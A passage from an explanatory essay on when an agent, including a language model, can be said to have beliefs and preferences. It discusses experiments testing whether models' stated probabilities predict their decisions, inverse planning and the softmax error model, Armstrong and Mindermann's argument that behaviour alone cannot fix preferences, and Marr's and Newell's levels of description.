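Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models. For each model, they used most of the cases to estimate t and b for each question and set the rest aside for two tests. In the first, they inferred the hidden number from the model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. In the second, they inferred the hidden number from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

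One measure of success was how often the prediction correctly ranked two cases with different responses. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower. Their choices had only a weak, noisy tendency to rise with the hidden number, whereas the most capable models came close to switching at a single point.

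Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible formula noticeably improved the predictions. If a second number had helped, it might have represented something other than belief in the state, such as a general willingness to say yes.

In these tests, the observer had already seen how the model answered the same question about other cases. Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting responses to unfamiliar kinds of question. They fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of instruction (thresholds, bets and costs), two of the three domains, or both, and predicted responses to what was left out. They assumed that the switching point would follow from the threshold or payoffs in the instructions, with the same adjustment for every question. For the most capable models, the ranking score was close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For less capable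 models, the predictions were considerably worse than when the observer had examples of the same question.

The difference seems to arise because weaker models don't apply the stated rule reliably. Smolin and Wilder illustrate this with three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched close to the stated thresholds, Qwen3 32B switched further from them, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B further still. Weaker models also switched at different points when the same problem came in a different form, often needing more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold.

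Misstated probabilities alone would not produce this pattern. A model that always reported half its real degree of belief and otherwise followed instructions would appear to switch at 10 per cent when told to switch at 20, but it would do so for thresholds, bets and costs alike. Caution about bets might explain part of the difference, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such caution would be irrational. They suggest that we can still usefully describe weaker models as having degrees of belief, since their choices vary with the hidden number under every kind of instruction. But a weaker model may not work out a probability and then apply the rule to it.

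For the best models, asking directly for the probability measured the belief almost as well as using all the other responses together. The direct answer achieved over 90 per cent of the other responses' predictive success above chance. It was much worse at predicting what weaker models would do.

Most of the experiment gives little evidence of what the models themselves prefer. Twelve of the 16 questions state a threshold, a payoff or a ratio of costs, so the instructions take the place of the model's own preferences. A model that had no preferences about patients but followed instructions well would do as well on these questions as one that preferred them to be healthy. Only the plain decision leaves the model to weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary test. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds its questions in a similar way. For a threshold of 20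 per cent, it might ask whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays 500. It asks for the probability in a separate prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs, so the payoffs can't influence the reported belief, but the decision prompts still state the amounts at stake.

The problems are also very simple, with two possible states and a single response each. The woman on her way to the shop, by contrast, has beliefs about the car park, the milk, the weather and her doctor, and combines them over the whole morning. Smolin and Wilder say their problems cover only a very limited part of what people use language models for, and that researchers should next try tasks that require more than one decision.

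### What counts as predicting well enough

Smolin and Wilder take their idea of belief from *What Does ChatGPT Want?* by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). The paper summarizes interpretationism as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

How well the hypothesis predicts the weaker language models depends on what "rational" means. If it means doing what the instructions imply for someone with that degree of belief, the hypothesis predicts them poorly. If it means only that choices rise with belief, we can predict them somewhat better, because we can estimate the degree of belief at which each model switches. Two observers could therefore agree about all of a model's responses but disagree about whether it satisfies the definition.

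The definition also needs a standard for "sufficiently". The ranking scores rise gradually from weak models to strong ones, with no obvious point at which belief begins. Smolin and Wilder don't propose one, and conclude only that belief is a useful description of the most capable models in these settings. That claim can be true to a greater or lesser degree, but under the definition a system either has a certain belief or doesn't. People's scores on the same 16 questions could serve as a benchmark. If doctors scored 0.75 because they were inconsistent about bets and thresholds, we could hardly use a score of 0.8 as a reason to deny that a language model had beliefs.

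We might also ask which alternatives the hypothesis has to predict better than. A hospital program might calculate each patient's risk of kidney disease from a fixed formula and compare it with a threshold that a doctor types in. One hidden number would predict the program's decisions perfectly, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patients. Wilder similarly says in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He thinks that for a system to have beliefs, we must be able to predict it by treating it as at least somewhat rational, but the hospital program seems to pass that test too.

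Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that Dennett and others avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers by requiring that beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour better than its physical makeup or design does. This requirement also excludes the hospital program, since anyone who knows its formula can predict its output without mentioning beliefs. Nobody can predict a large language model's answers from a formula that simple. But the alternatives that Smolin and Wilder tried, a second hidden number and a more flexible curve, are variations on the same account, so they don't show that beliefs explain the answers better than a different kind of account would. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

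The definition also requires us to decide which system we are talking about. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually not as well as answers that followed the same reasoning. If one run of a model comes to suspect a player of being the werewolf and another run clears him, we can predict each run better by giving it its own belief than by attributing a single belief to the underlying model. Whether the single belief would still predict both runs "sufficiently well" depends on how much accuracy we require.

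## Inferring beliefs and preferences from agents who make mistakes

Smolin and Wilder could infer a degree of belief from a model's answers only because they assumed a formula connecting the two. Inverse planning uses the same idea to infer what an agent wants. We assume a rule by which beliefs and preferences produce actions, calculate how probable the agent's actions would be under each possible set of beliefs and preferences, and then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each set is given the actions.

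Suppose a woman leaves home for either the shop or the park, and we think these equally likely. She turns left, which makes her walk two minutes shorter if she is going to the shop and two minutes longer if she is going to the park. If we assume she takes the shorter route 88 per cent of the time, she would turn left with probability 0.88 on her way to the shop and 0.12 on her way to the park. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each figure by how likely we thought that destination was, then scale the results to add up to 1, which gives a probability of 0.88 that she is going to the shop. If we knew that she goes to the park four times as often as the shop, the probability would be 0.65. If we thought she chose her route at random, we would learn nothing from the turn.

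### What people assume when they attribute goals

The 1995 experiment with the jumping circle suggested that even infants expect agents to take efficient routes. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the needless jump than at the straight path. They had already watched the circle jump many times, and the straight path was new to them, so they weren't just looking at whatever was unfamiliar. Other infants, who had seen the same jump with the barrier out of the circle's way, showed no such difference.

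*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, concludes that 12-month-olds can adopt Dennett's intentional stance. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) extends the finding to 9-month-olds but interprets it more cautiously, proposing that infants relate the circle's actions to its goal and surroundings without attributing mental states to it. According to *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), infants assume that an action achieves its goal by the most efficient means available, and only later apply the same principle to beliefs and desires. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that other psychologists have suggested infants rely on cues in the movement itself. Such cues can't easily explain why the same jump affected the two groups differently.

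In the first experiment in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), 16 adults watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes a solid wall stood in the way, and in others the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to B. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought it about equally likely to be heading for A or B. When it went around a wall with a gap, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although its latest movements fitted both. A dot heading for B would probably have used the gap.

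In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths taken by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with three inverse planning models and with a simple rule based only on the alien's latest movement. The table gives the average correlations.

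| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, and a few displays accounted for most of the difference. The third experiment gives better evidence of inverse planning. When a dot made a detour through the same spot from several starting points, people inferred that it wanted to visit that spot and expected it to do so again. They inferred this more readily from longer detours, which are harder to dismiss as mistakes.

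All three inverse planning models allowed the dot to make mistakes, but the best estimate of how many it made depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted people's ratings best when it assumed a very unreliable dot, because it could explain detours only as errors. The model with changing goals could explain some detours as sensible, so it fitted best with a more reliable dot. We therefore can't estimate how often an agent makes mistakes without also deciding what it might be trying to do.

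### The softmax rule

Baker and colleagues represented mistakes with the softmax rule. For a choice between two options, A and B, with utilities uA and uB, it is:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here b measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If b is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if b is very large, it almost always picks the better option. If b is negative, it usually picks the worse one. Three quite different agents can make the same choices:

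| b | uA − uB | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.88 |

The agents with b = 1 and b = 2 both prefer A. If we double b and halve all of an agent's utilities, the rule predicts the same choices, so we can't measure b and the size of the utilities separately. This matters little if we only want to know how the agent ranks its options.

The agent with b = −1 prefers B. In the example of the walk, an observer who assumed b = −1 and counted each minute as a loss of 1 would assign a probability of 0.88 to the woman going to the park. Watching more of her choices wouldn't help, because reversing the sign of b and of all her utilities leaves the probability of every choice the same.

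### Any behaviour fits any preferences

The softmax rule is only one error model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without assuming a particular error model. They divide an agent into its utilities and a "planner", a rule that turns any set of utilities into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing.

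For any behaviour and any utilities, some planner turns those utilities into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the utilities and produce the behaviour regardless. If a woman takes her umbrella on dark mornings and leaves it at home on bright ones, we can say that she wants to get soaked and that this desire has no effect on what she does.

Three explanations of this kind are especially easy to construct:

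| | Her utilities | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever she actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Always takes the option with the highest utility |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the option with the lowest utility |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Takes the umbrella on dark mornings, whatever the utilities |

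The maximiser wants only to take her umbrella on dark mornings and leave it behind on bright ones, while the minimiser hates doing exactly this and does it every day. Neither explanation involves staying dry, so we can't use either to infer whether she would want a lift from a friend.

The friend would have a serious problem if he had to rely on her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about acting for someone whose utilities are unknown. The friend's loss is how far he falls short of the best he could have done by her utilities. Whatever he does, she might have utilities for which his loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could produce on any utilities.

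### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these explanations by preferring simpler ones, because all three are about as simple as an explanation can be, even if they seem contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's behaviour is 1,000 characters long. A program for her planner and her utilities can't be much shorter, because we could get her behaviour by running the planner on the utilities. But to say that she has no preferences and simply behaves like this, we need only the 1,000 characters and a line or two more. The same is true of the maximiser and the minimiser. Even if the 1,000-character program works by calculating what someone with ordinary preferences and biases would do, we could still combine it with the claim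 that she has no preferences.

Simplicity can't rule out reversed preferences either. We can alter any sensible explanation of her behavior by negating both her utilities and the input to her planner. In the new explanation, which is only slightly longer, she prefers being wet but chooses as if she preferred being dry.

The argument depends on the programming language. In a language where a single symbol stood for the sensible explanation, that explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little space. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security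 number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is at best as simple as the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't select it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out a planner that ignores utilities, because such a planner runs as quickly as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring only the utilities to be simple would favour the agent with no preferences. Requiring the planner and the utilities to be about equally complex would exclude all three contrived explanations, but we could get around this by combining two of them, using one in some situations and the other in the rest. This rule also wouldn't exclude reversed preferences.

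### The wasp in the sugar trap

The usual mistake is to assume that the agent is too competent. The online essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. If we assume that the wasp knows what will happen and chooses the best means to its goal, the best explanation is that it wants to be trapped. A desire for sugar for the nest explains its behavior less well, because a fully competent wasp with that goal would have stayed away.

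We can correct this by allowing the wasp to be wrong about the trap. Suppose the wasp values sugar water at 10 if it can bring it back to the nest, nectar from a nearby flower at 4, and food it never brings home at 0. If it knew that its chance of escape was 0.02, the trap would be worth 0.2 to it and it would choose the flower. If it believes the chance is 0.9, the trap is worth 9 and it flies in. Any estimate above 0.4 would also lead it to choose the trap.

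Limited knowledge can also hide an animal's preferences. In another of the essay's examples, an animal can't distinguish sweet berries from poisonous ones. If sweet berries are worth 2 and poisonous ones −100, it does best to avoid all the berries when more than 1 in 51 is poisonous. An observer who could tell the berries apart, and thought the animal could too, would conclude that it disliked sweet ones. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most games seems to be trying to lose, unless we allow for how few moves ahead he can see.

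However, we can make almost any goal fit an agent's behaviour by attributing false beliefs to the agent. The essay conjectures that even a simple goal could fit any behaviour if the beliefs were complicated enough. So we need some further reason to think that the wasp overestimates its chance of escape. We could test whether it flies into similar containers without sugar, as it should if it wants to be trapped, or whether it leaves with the sugar when we open the trap. We could also find out whether wasps can detect the barrier that keeps them in.

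### Modelling particular mistakes

We can specify which mistakes an agent might make instead of leaving the error model free. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience. In one version, an agent divides the value of anything by 1 plus the delay before she gets it. If the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to her now, so she would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 to her now and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she would rather wait the extra day, though she will prefer the $100 when the 30th day comes.

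Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a woman and a doughnut is worth 6, but she discounts each for delay, dividing its value by one plus the number of minutes she must wait. When she sets out, the café is three minutes away and a doughnut shop on the same road is two minutes away. The meal is then worth 2.5 to her and the doughnut 2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still a minute away, is worth 5, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

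Evans and colleagues built a model that infers an agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience and reliability together. They gave it three trips, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at a café that the agent reached by a longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as a random error.

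Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this could easily be an even split. People agreed more clearly on the role of temptation when they had other evidence. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested the agent preferred the café. The explanations they rated highest were that the agent had given in to temptation or was avoiding it. People without this background, who wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. Some suggested, for instance, that the agent didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. All these experiments compare the model with human judgement, so they can't show that either is right about what such an agent wants.

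*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on false beliefs. In its experiment, a player searches boxes for keys that open doors so that she can reach one of four gems. An observer knows neither which gem she wants nor where she thinks the keys are. The paper's model evaluates many combinations of goals and beliefs. It assumes that she estimates how long she would take to reach the gem after each possible move, averaged over the places where she thinks the keys might be, and then chooses a move by the softmax rule.

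If an agent looking for a key walks away from box 1 and opens box 3, she probably thought the key was in box 3. If that box is empty and she then passes box 2 on her way to box 1, she probably now thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2. A model that makes such inferences reached conclusions that correlated highly with people's ratings of statements about the agent's beliefs. In the model, she can be badly wrong about where the keys are, but she always gives up a belief when she sees that it is false. Zhi-Xuan and others had earlier modelled agents who plan only a limited way ahead, so that an observer can infer their goal even from a plan that fails.

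### When the error model is wrong

The damage from a wrong error model depends on how it is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an observer who uses the softmax rule with the wrong value of b. If b is really 2 and the observer assumes it is 1, every difference in utility seems twice as large as it is, but the ranking of the options is still correct. The paper also covers agents who are slightly mistaken about the aim of their task. In new situations, the utilities inferred from such an agent work about as well as the agent's own behaviour would.

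These results don't cover agents who never make mistakes. If someone chooses A over B every time, the difference in utility could be any positive number. If she chooses A 88 per cent of the time and we know that b is 1, we can infer that the difference is 2. Her mistakes allow us to measure how strongly she prefers A, provided that they follow the rule.

Systematic mistakes are more damaging. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose someone with the same wish smokes on nine days out of ten. An observer who assumes the softmax rule with b = 1 will infer that smoking is worth 2.2 more to him than not smoking. More observations will make the observer more confident of this figure, which will predict the smoker's behaviour very well. But if his wish to quit reflects his real preference, the figure has the wrong sign. Anyone who thinks, as Thoma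 does, that preferences just summarise choices would deny that the observer has made an error.

Another common error is to assume that an agent always chooses in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect choices, including the one by Evans and colleagues, treat the agent's behaviour as fixed over time. Suppose a woman moves to a new town with two cafés and visits each ten times to find out what they are like. Over the next 20 visits, she goes to the one she likes better 18 times. With b = 1, those 20 visits imply a difference in utility of 2.2. Including the first 20 visits lowers the estimate to 0.85. Here the wrong error model makes her preference look much weaker than it is, though it doesn't reverse it.

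### Varied situations and verbal reports

We can often learn more by watching an agent in different situations. If the woman who turned left turns right on a day when the left-hand road to the shop is closed, she probably wants to get to the shop rather than to turn left. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the consequences of an agent's actions differ enough between the situations we observe, the utilities we infer will also work in new situations, even if we can't identify those utilities completely.

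This kind of inference assumes that the woman's utilities and her way of choosing stay the same when the road closes. The inference doesn't help if the error model is unconstrained, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do on every road and still can't infer her preferences. A woman who wanted to avoid the shop and always chose the worst route for her purpose would also change direction.

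Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which will lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the cards he needs. These preferences are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible in both cases.

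If we saw what she did when she knew Bob's cards, we could usually tell which she wanted, but we would be assuming that she tries to get what she wants in both hands. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we might also find out by examining the algorithm that produced her choice, if we could tell what its parts represented.

We could also ask Alice what she wants. Asking the smoker could tell us that he wishes to quit, which we couldn't learn from counting his cigarettes. But speech is also behaviour, so a complete description of what people do already includes what they would say. If we put no constraints on the error model, Alice might give the same answer because she wants money and says so, or because she wants to flatter Bob and is disposed to say the opposite of what she wants. To use her answer, we have to assume that she knows her preferences and is willing to report them.

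That assumption is reasonable for many preferences but not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values vary with the order of the questions, and that people often fail to notice their own biases. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about how to choose in the Allais problem in 1974, some changed their minds about which choice was rational. If we had asked one of these people whether an earlier choice was a mistake, the answer would have depended on whether we asked before or after they changed their mind.

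### Stating what we assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer an agent's preferences, we need assumptions that we can't derive from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern what an agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their conclusion supports starting from some assumption about the agent, but that assumption needn't be that she chooses well.

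Even a modest assumption about someone's preferences can help us infer others. Suppose the options in the softmax table are staying dry and getting wet. If we assume that the woman would rather be dry, we can reject the explanation with b = −1, and the other two differ only in scale. If b is the same for all her choices, it must be positive, so we can also infer from her choice of drinks whether she prefers tea to coffee. But if b could be positive for umbrellas and negative for drinks, we couldn't infer this from knowing that she likes to be dry. We have to assume both something about her preferences and that her mistakes follow the same pattern across choices.

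We can infer preferences even from a pattern of bad choices, provided we know the pattern. If we somehow knew that b was −1 for everything the woman did, we could infer her preferences as accurately as if it were 1, although she would usually choose the worse option. Assuming near-optimal choice is convenient because it rules out agents like this without our having to study them. But when an agent's mistakes are systematic, as the smoker's may be, this assumption can lead us to infer the wrong preferences, and a more specific assumption about how the agent goes wrong will work better.

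People make assumptions of this kind about one another all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational and what that person really wants. Since behaviour and simplicity don't determine this, people who agree must share further assumptions. But the agreement is far from complete. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, which Miller attributed to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in what they knew.

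## What an attribution says about the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested that we might find out what Alice wanted in the poker game by examining the algorithm that produced her choice. An algorithm is the step-by-step process by which a system turns inputs into behaviour. When we explain a choice by someone's beliefs and preferences, we rarely mention the algorithm behind it, and the same explanation may be true of agents that work in quite different ways.

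### Marr's levels and Newell's knowledge level

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds prices because addition is the operation defined by what we expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

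The middle level is how the register represents numbers and which algorithm it applies to them. It might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost ones first and carrying, or it might use binary, in which 37 is 100101. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of transistors. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier paper, described four levels and called them "nearly independent". They are not fully independent because, for example, the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms available.

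*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) made a related proposal. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electrical devices through logic circuits to programs. A programmer can work without knowing much about circuits, even though circuits carry out everything a program does. Newell added a level above the program, at which a system has only knowledge and goals. To predict what the system will do, we assume that it uses what it knows to achieve its goals. Newell called this assumption the principle of rationality.

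Newell's level is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Marr's top level is less demanding, because we can say that a cash register adds, and why it should add, without attributing knowledge or goals to it.

A knowledge-level description leaves out how an agent represents a problem, as one of Newell's examples shows. Suppose we remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and ask whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. Someone who imagines laying the dominoes in different ways could try for years, but someone who counts colours will see that it can't be done, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the board has 32 of one and 30 of the other. Both people know the rules and the shape of the board, and the answer follows from what they know. If we assume they use all their knowledge, we will predict that both answer correctly.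 To explain why only one of them does, we have to say how each represents the problem.

### Three chess players

Suppose three machines play the chess ending in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. The first uses a stored table that gives the best move for every position. The table is easy to store because there are at most 249,984 ways to place three pieces on the board. The second is a search program. It tries each legal move, each reply and so on for several moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best score if Black also plays well. The third is a network that turns the position into a list of numbers and computes a score for each move through layers of multiplication and addition. Its designers trained it on the table, adjusting the multipliers until the best moves got the highest scores.

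With ten seconds a move, all three play the same moves. When White's rook cuts the black king off from half the board, we can say that the machine wants to give checkmate and believes that this will confine the king. We can predict its next move in the same way, whichever machine it is. But some changes would probably separate them:

| Change | Table | Search program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
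| A hundredth of a second a move | Plays the same moves, if it can look them up in time | Looks fewer moves ahead and misses some checkmates | Plays the same moves, if it can finish its fixed number of steps |
| An extra white knight | Has no entry for the position | Finds a good move, if it has the rule for knights | Gives some move, perhaps a poor one |
| Damage | With 1 per cent of its entries missing, fails in those positions and plays perfectly in the rest | Without its routine for moving the rook backwards, never retreats the rook | With 1 per cent of its connections missing, plays slightly worse in many positions |

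Vision scientists have used failures to tell algorithms apart. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail very differently when we push them to their limits or deprive them of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Both performed the same computation, but experiments on people's vision counted against the first and supported the second.

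A machine's algorithm can also change while its knowledge stays the same. If the search program saved the result of every search, it would gradually turn into a table. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes learning that only makes a system more efficient from learning that changes what it knows. The search program would learn only in the first way.

The attribution does not fit all three machines equally well, however, because fewer mechanisms can make an attribution true when it covers more situations. If we say that a machine knows how to play chess and wants to win, we expect it to play sensibly with an extra knight, and the table can't. We would have to say that the table knows only what to do with a king and a rook.

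### Borrowed intelligence

Dennett held in 1971 that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any account of a system's design. He thought that his prediction about mathematicians and seven times five would hold just as well for any Martians we could talk to. So its success is no evidence of how human brains multiply.

He described explanations of this kind as taking out a loan of intelligence. If a psychologist says that one part of the brain sends a message to another, she assumes that the second part can understand it. If she stops there, she has explained a person's intelligence by the intelligence of something inside the person. To repay the loan, she has to describe a mechanism that responds appropriately to the message without understanding anything.

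In the search program, it is easy to replace an attribution with a mechanism. We might begin by saying that the program notices when its rook is in danger. We then find a routine that lists the squares next to the black king and checks whether the rook is on one of them and undefended. The routine compares numbers, which a circuit can do. Dennett recommended using attributions this way, and thought that artificial intelligence had progressed by describing a problem in terms of information and decisions and then working toward a design. He objected only to treating the first description as a finished psychological theory, since it assumes the rationality that psychology is supposed to explain.

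### The queen that comes out early

Some attributions seem to correspond to nothing in particular inside the system. Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful way to predict its play, but the program contained nothing about getting the queen out early. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports Robert Cummins's suggestion for how this could happen. Suppose a program prefers to move its less valuable pieces first, but also prefers aggressive moves. Low-ranking pieces can rarely make aggressive moves near the start of a game, so the queen tends to come out early.

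Fodor held that a belief–desire explanation works only if it picks out internal states that have the right content and cause the behaviour. As Chandler explains, he allowed that people also attribute beliefs and desires in other cases, but thought these attributions had no explanatory force of their own. He compared them to calling impure liquids water, when what quenches our thirst is the H₂O in them. Fodor and Cummins both took the queen example to be about know-how. On this view, the program has to represent the board and the moves it considers, but it doesn't have to represent the rules it uses to choose among them.

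Fodor also argued from the success of everyday predictions based on beliefs and desires. If the only serious explanation for this success is that the brain contains states organised in the same way, we should accept that explanation. This would contradict Dennett's claim that successful prediction confirms no particular design. Trained networks weaken Fodor's argument because they can produce complicated behaviour without anyone having given them sentence-like states or rules for manipulating them. Some networks may develop such states in training, but we can't assume so just because we can predict their behaviour.

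Chandler defends explanations without internal representations by appealing to function. A fungus that strangles roundworms has a trigger that responds to their touch, but nothing in it represents a dead worm. Chandler says the fungus tacitly desires to kill the worm, because killing worms is the function of this behaviour. Planets don't tacitly believe Kepler's laws, since their motion has no function. He also says that no belief is an internal state, just as the lead in an animal's pouch is not the same thing as the animal's tendency to sink.

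He also treats bringing the queen out early as a tacit desire, because he assumes the program's designers built it to do so. If this behavior was an unwanted side effect, as the programmer's criticism suggests, his account gives no reason to attribute the desire, even though attributing it would predict the program's moves just as well.

We could test the attribution by setting up an opening in which a pawn can make several aggressive moves but the queen can make only quiet ones. A program that wanted its queen out would make a quiet queen move, whereas one that followed Cummins's two rules would push the pawn. If the program pushed the pawn, the attribution would still summarise its play in ordinary openings, but we would have no reason to think it was trying to bring its queen out.

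### Block's machine

Ned Block, whose vending machine example appeared earlier, raised a more general objection in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It talks as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

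This is a problem for interpretationists, because we could predict the machine's remarks by supposing that it believed Paris was in France and wanted to be polite. Bennett's unity condition doesn't clearly exclude the machine either. The stored replies have little in common except that each is a sensible thing to say, and they are all sensible because the programmers chose them for that reason.

Dennett replied in 1985 that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge had only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So when something can hold any sensible conversation for an hour, we can be confident it isn't using a list. Dennett's argument is a good reason to take behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't refute Block, because a claim about what intelligence *is*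 should also be true of machines that nobody could build.

An interpretationist could instead object that an hour's conversation is too little behaviour, since the machine's list of replies would run out after that. But Block could imagine a longer list. Alternatively, the interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, and say that it seems stupid only because we are thinking about how it retrieves each line.

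Her best reply may be that the beliefs we attributed to the machine are its programmers' beliefs. Block himself said that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to them. It outputs that Paris is in France because the programmers believed this and wanted it to give sensible answers. In Dennett's terms, we have to repay the loan by explaining how the programmers think. But this reply concedes part of Block's point, since we have to know where the lines came from before we can tell whose beliefs they express.

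### Billiard players and gamblers

Dennett wrote that economics "presupposes what psychology must explain". In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), the economist Milton Friedman had defended predicting choices without describing how people make them, and gave the example of an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by assuming that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, estimated the angles by eye and did the calculations very quickly. We don't believe he does this, but we expect the predictions to work because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow get nearly the same results. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their expected returns, because firms that didn't come close would go out of business.

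The argument depends on near-optimal choice, so it gives us no reason to expect a beginner to play as if he knew the formulas. Even for the expert, it covers only the conditions in which he developed his skill. Suppose someone tells him that the cloth is damp and will slow the balls by a tenth. A player who used the formulas could adjust at once, but one who relied on practised movements might misjudge his first few shots.

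In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed an account of choices between gambles that is meant to describe the process as well as the result. They called it the priority heuristic. When people choose between two gambles that can't lose them money, it has up to three steps:

- Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
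- Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
- Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

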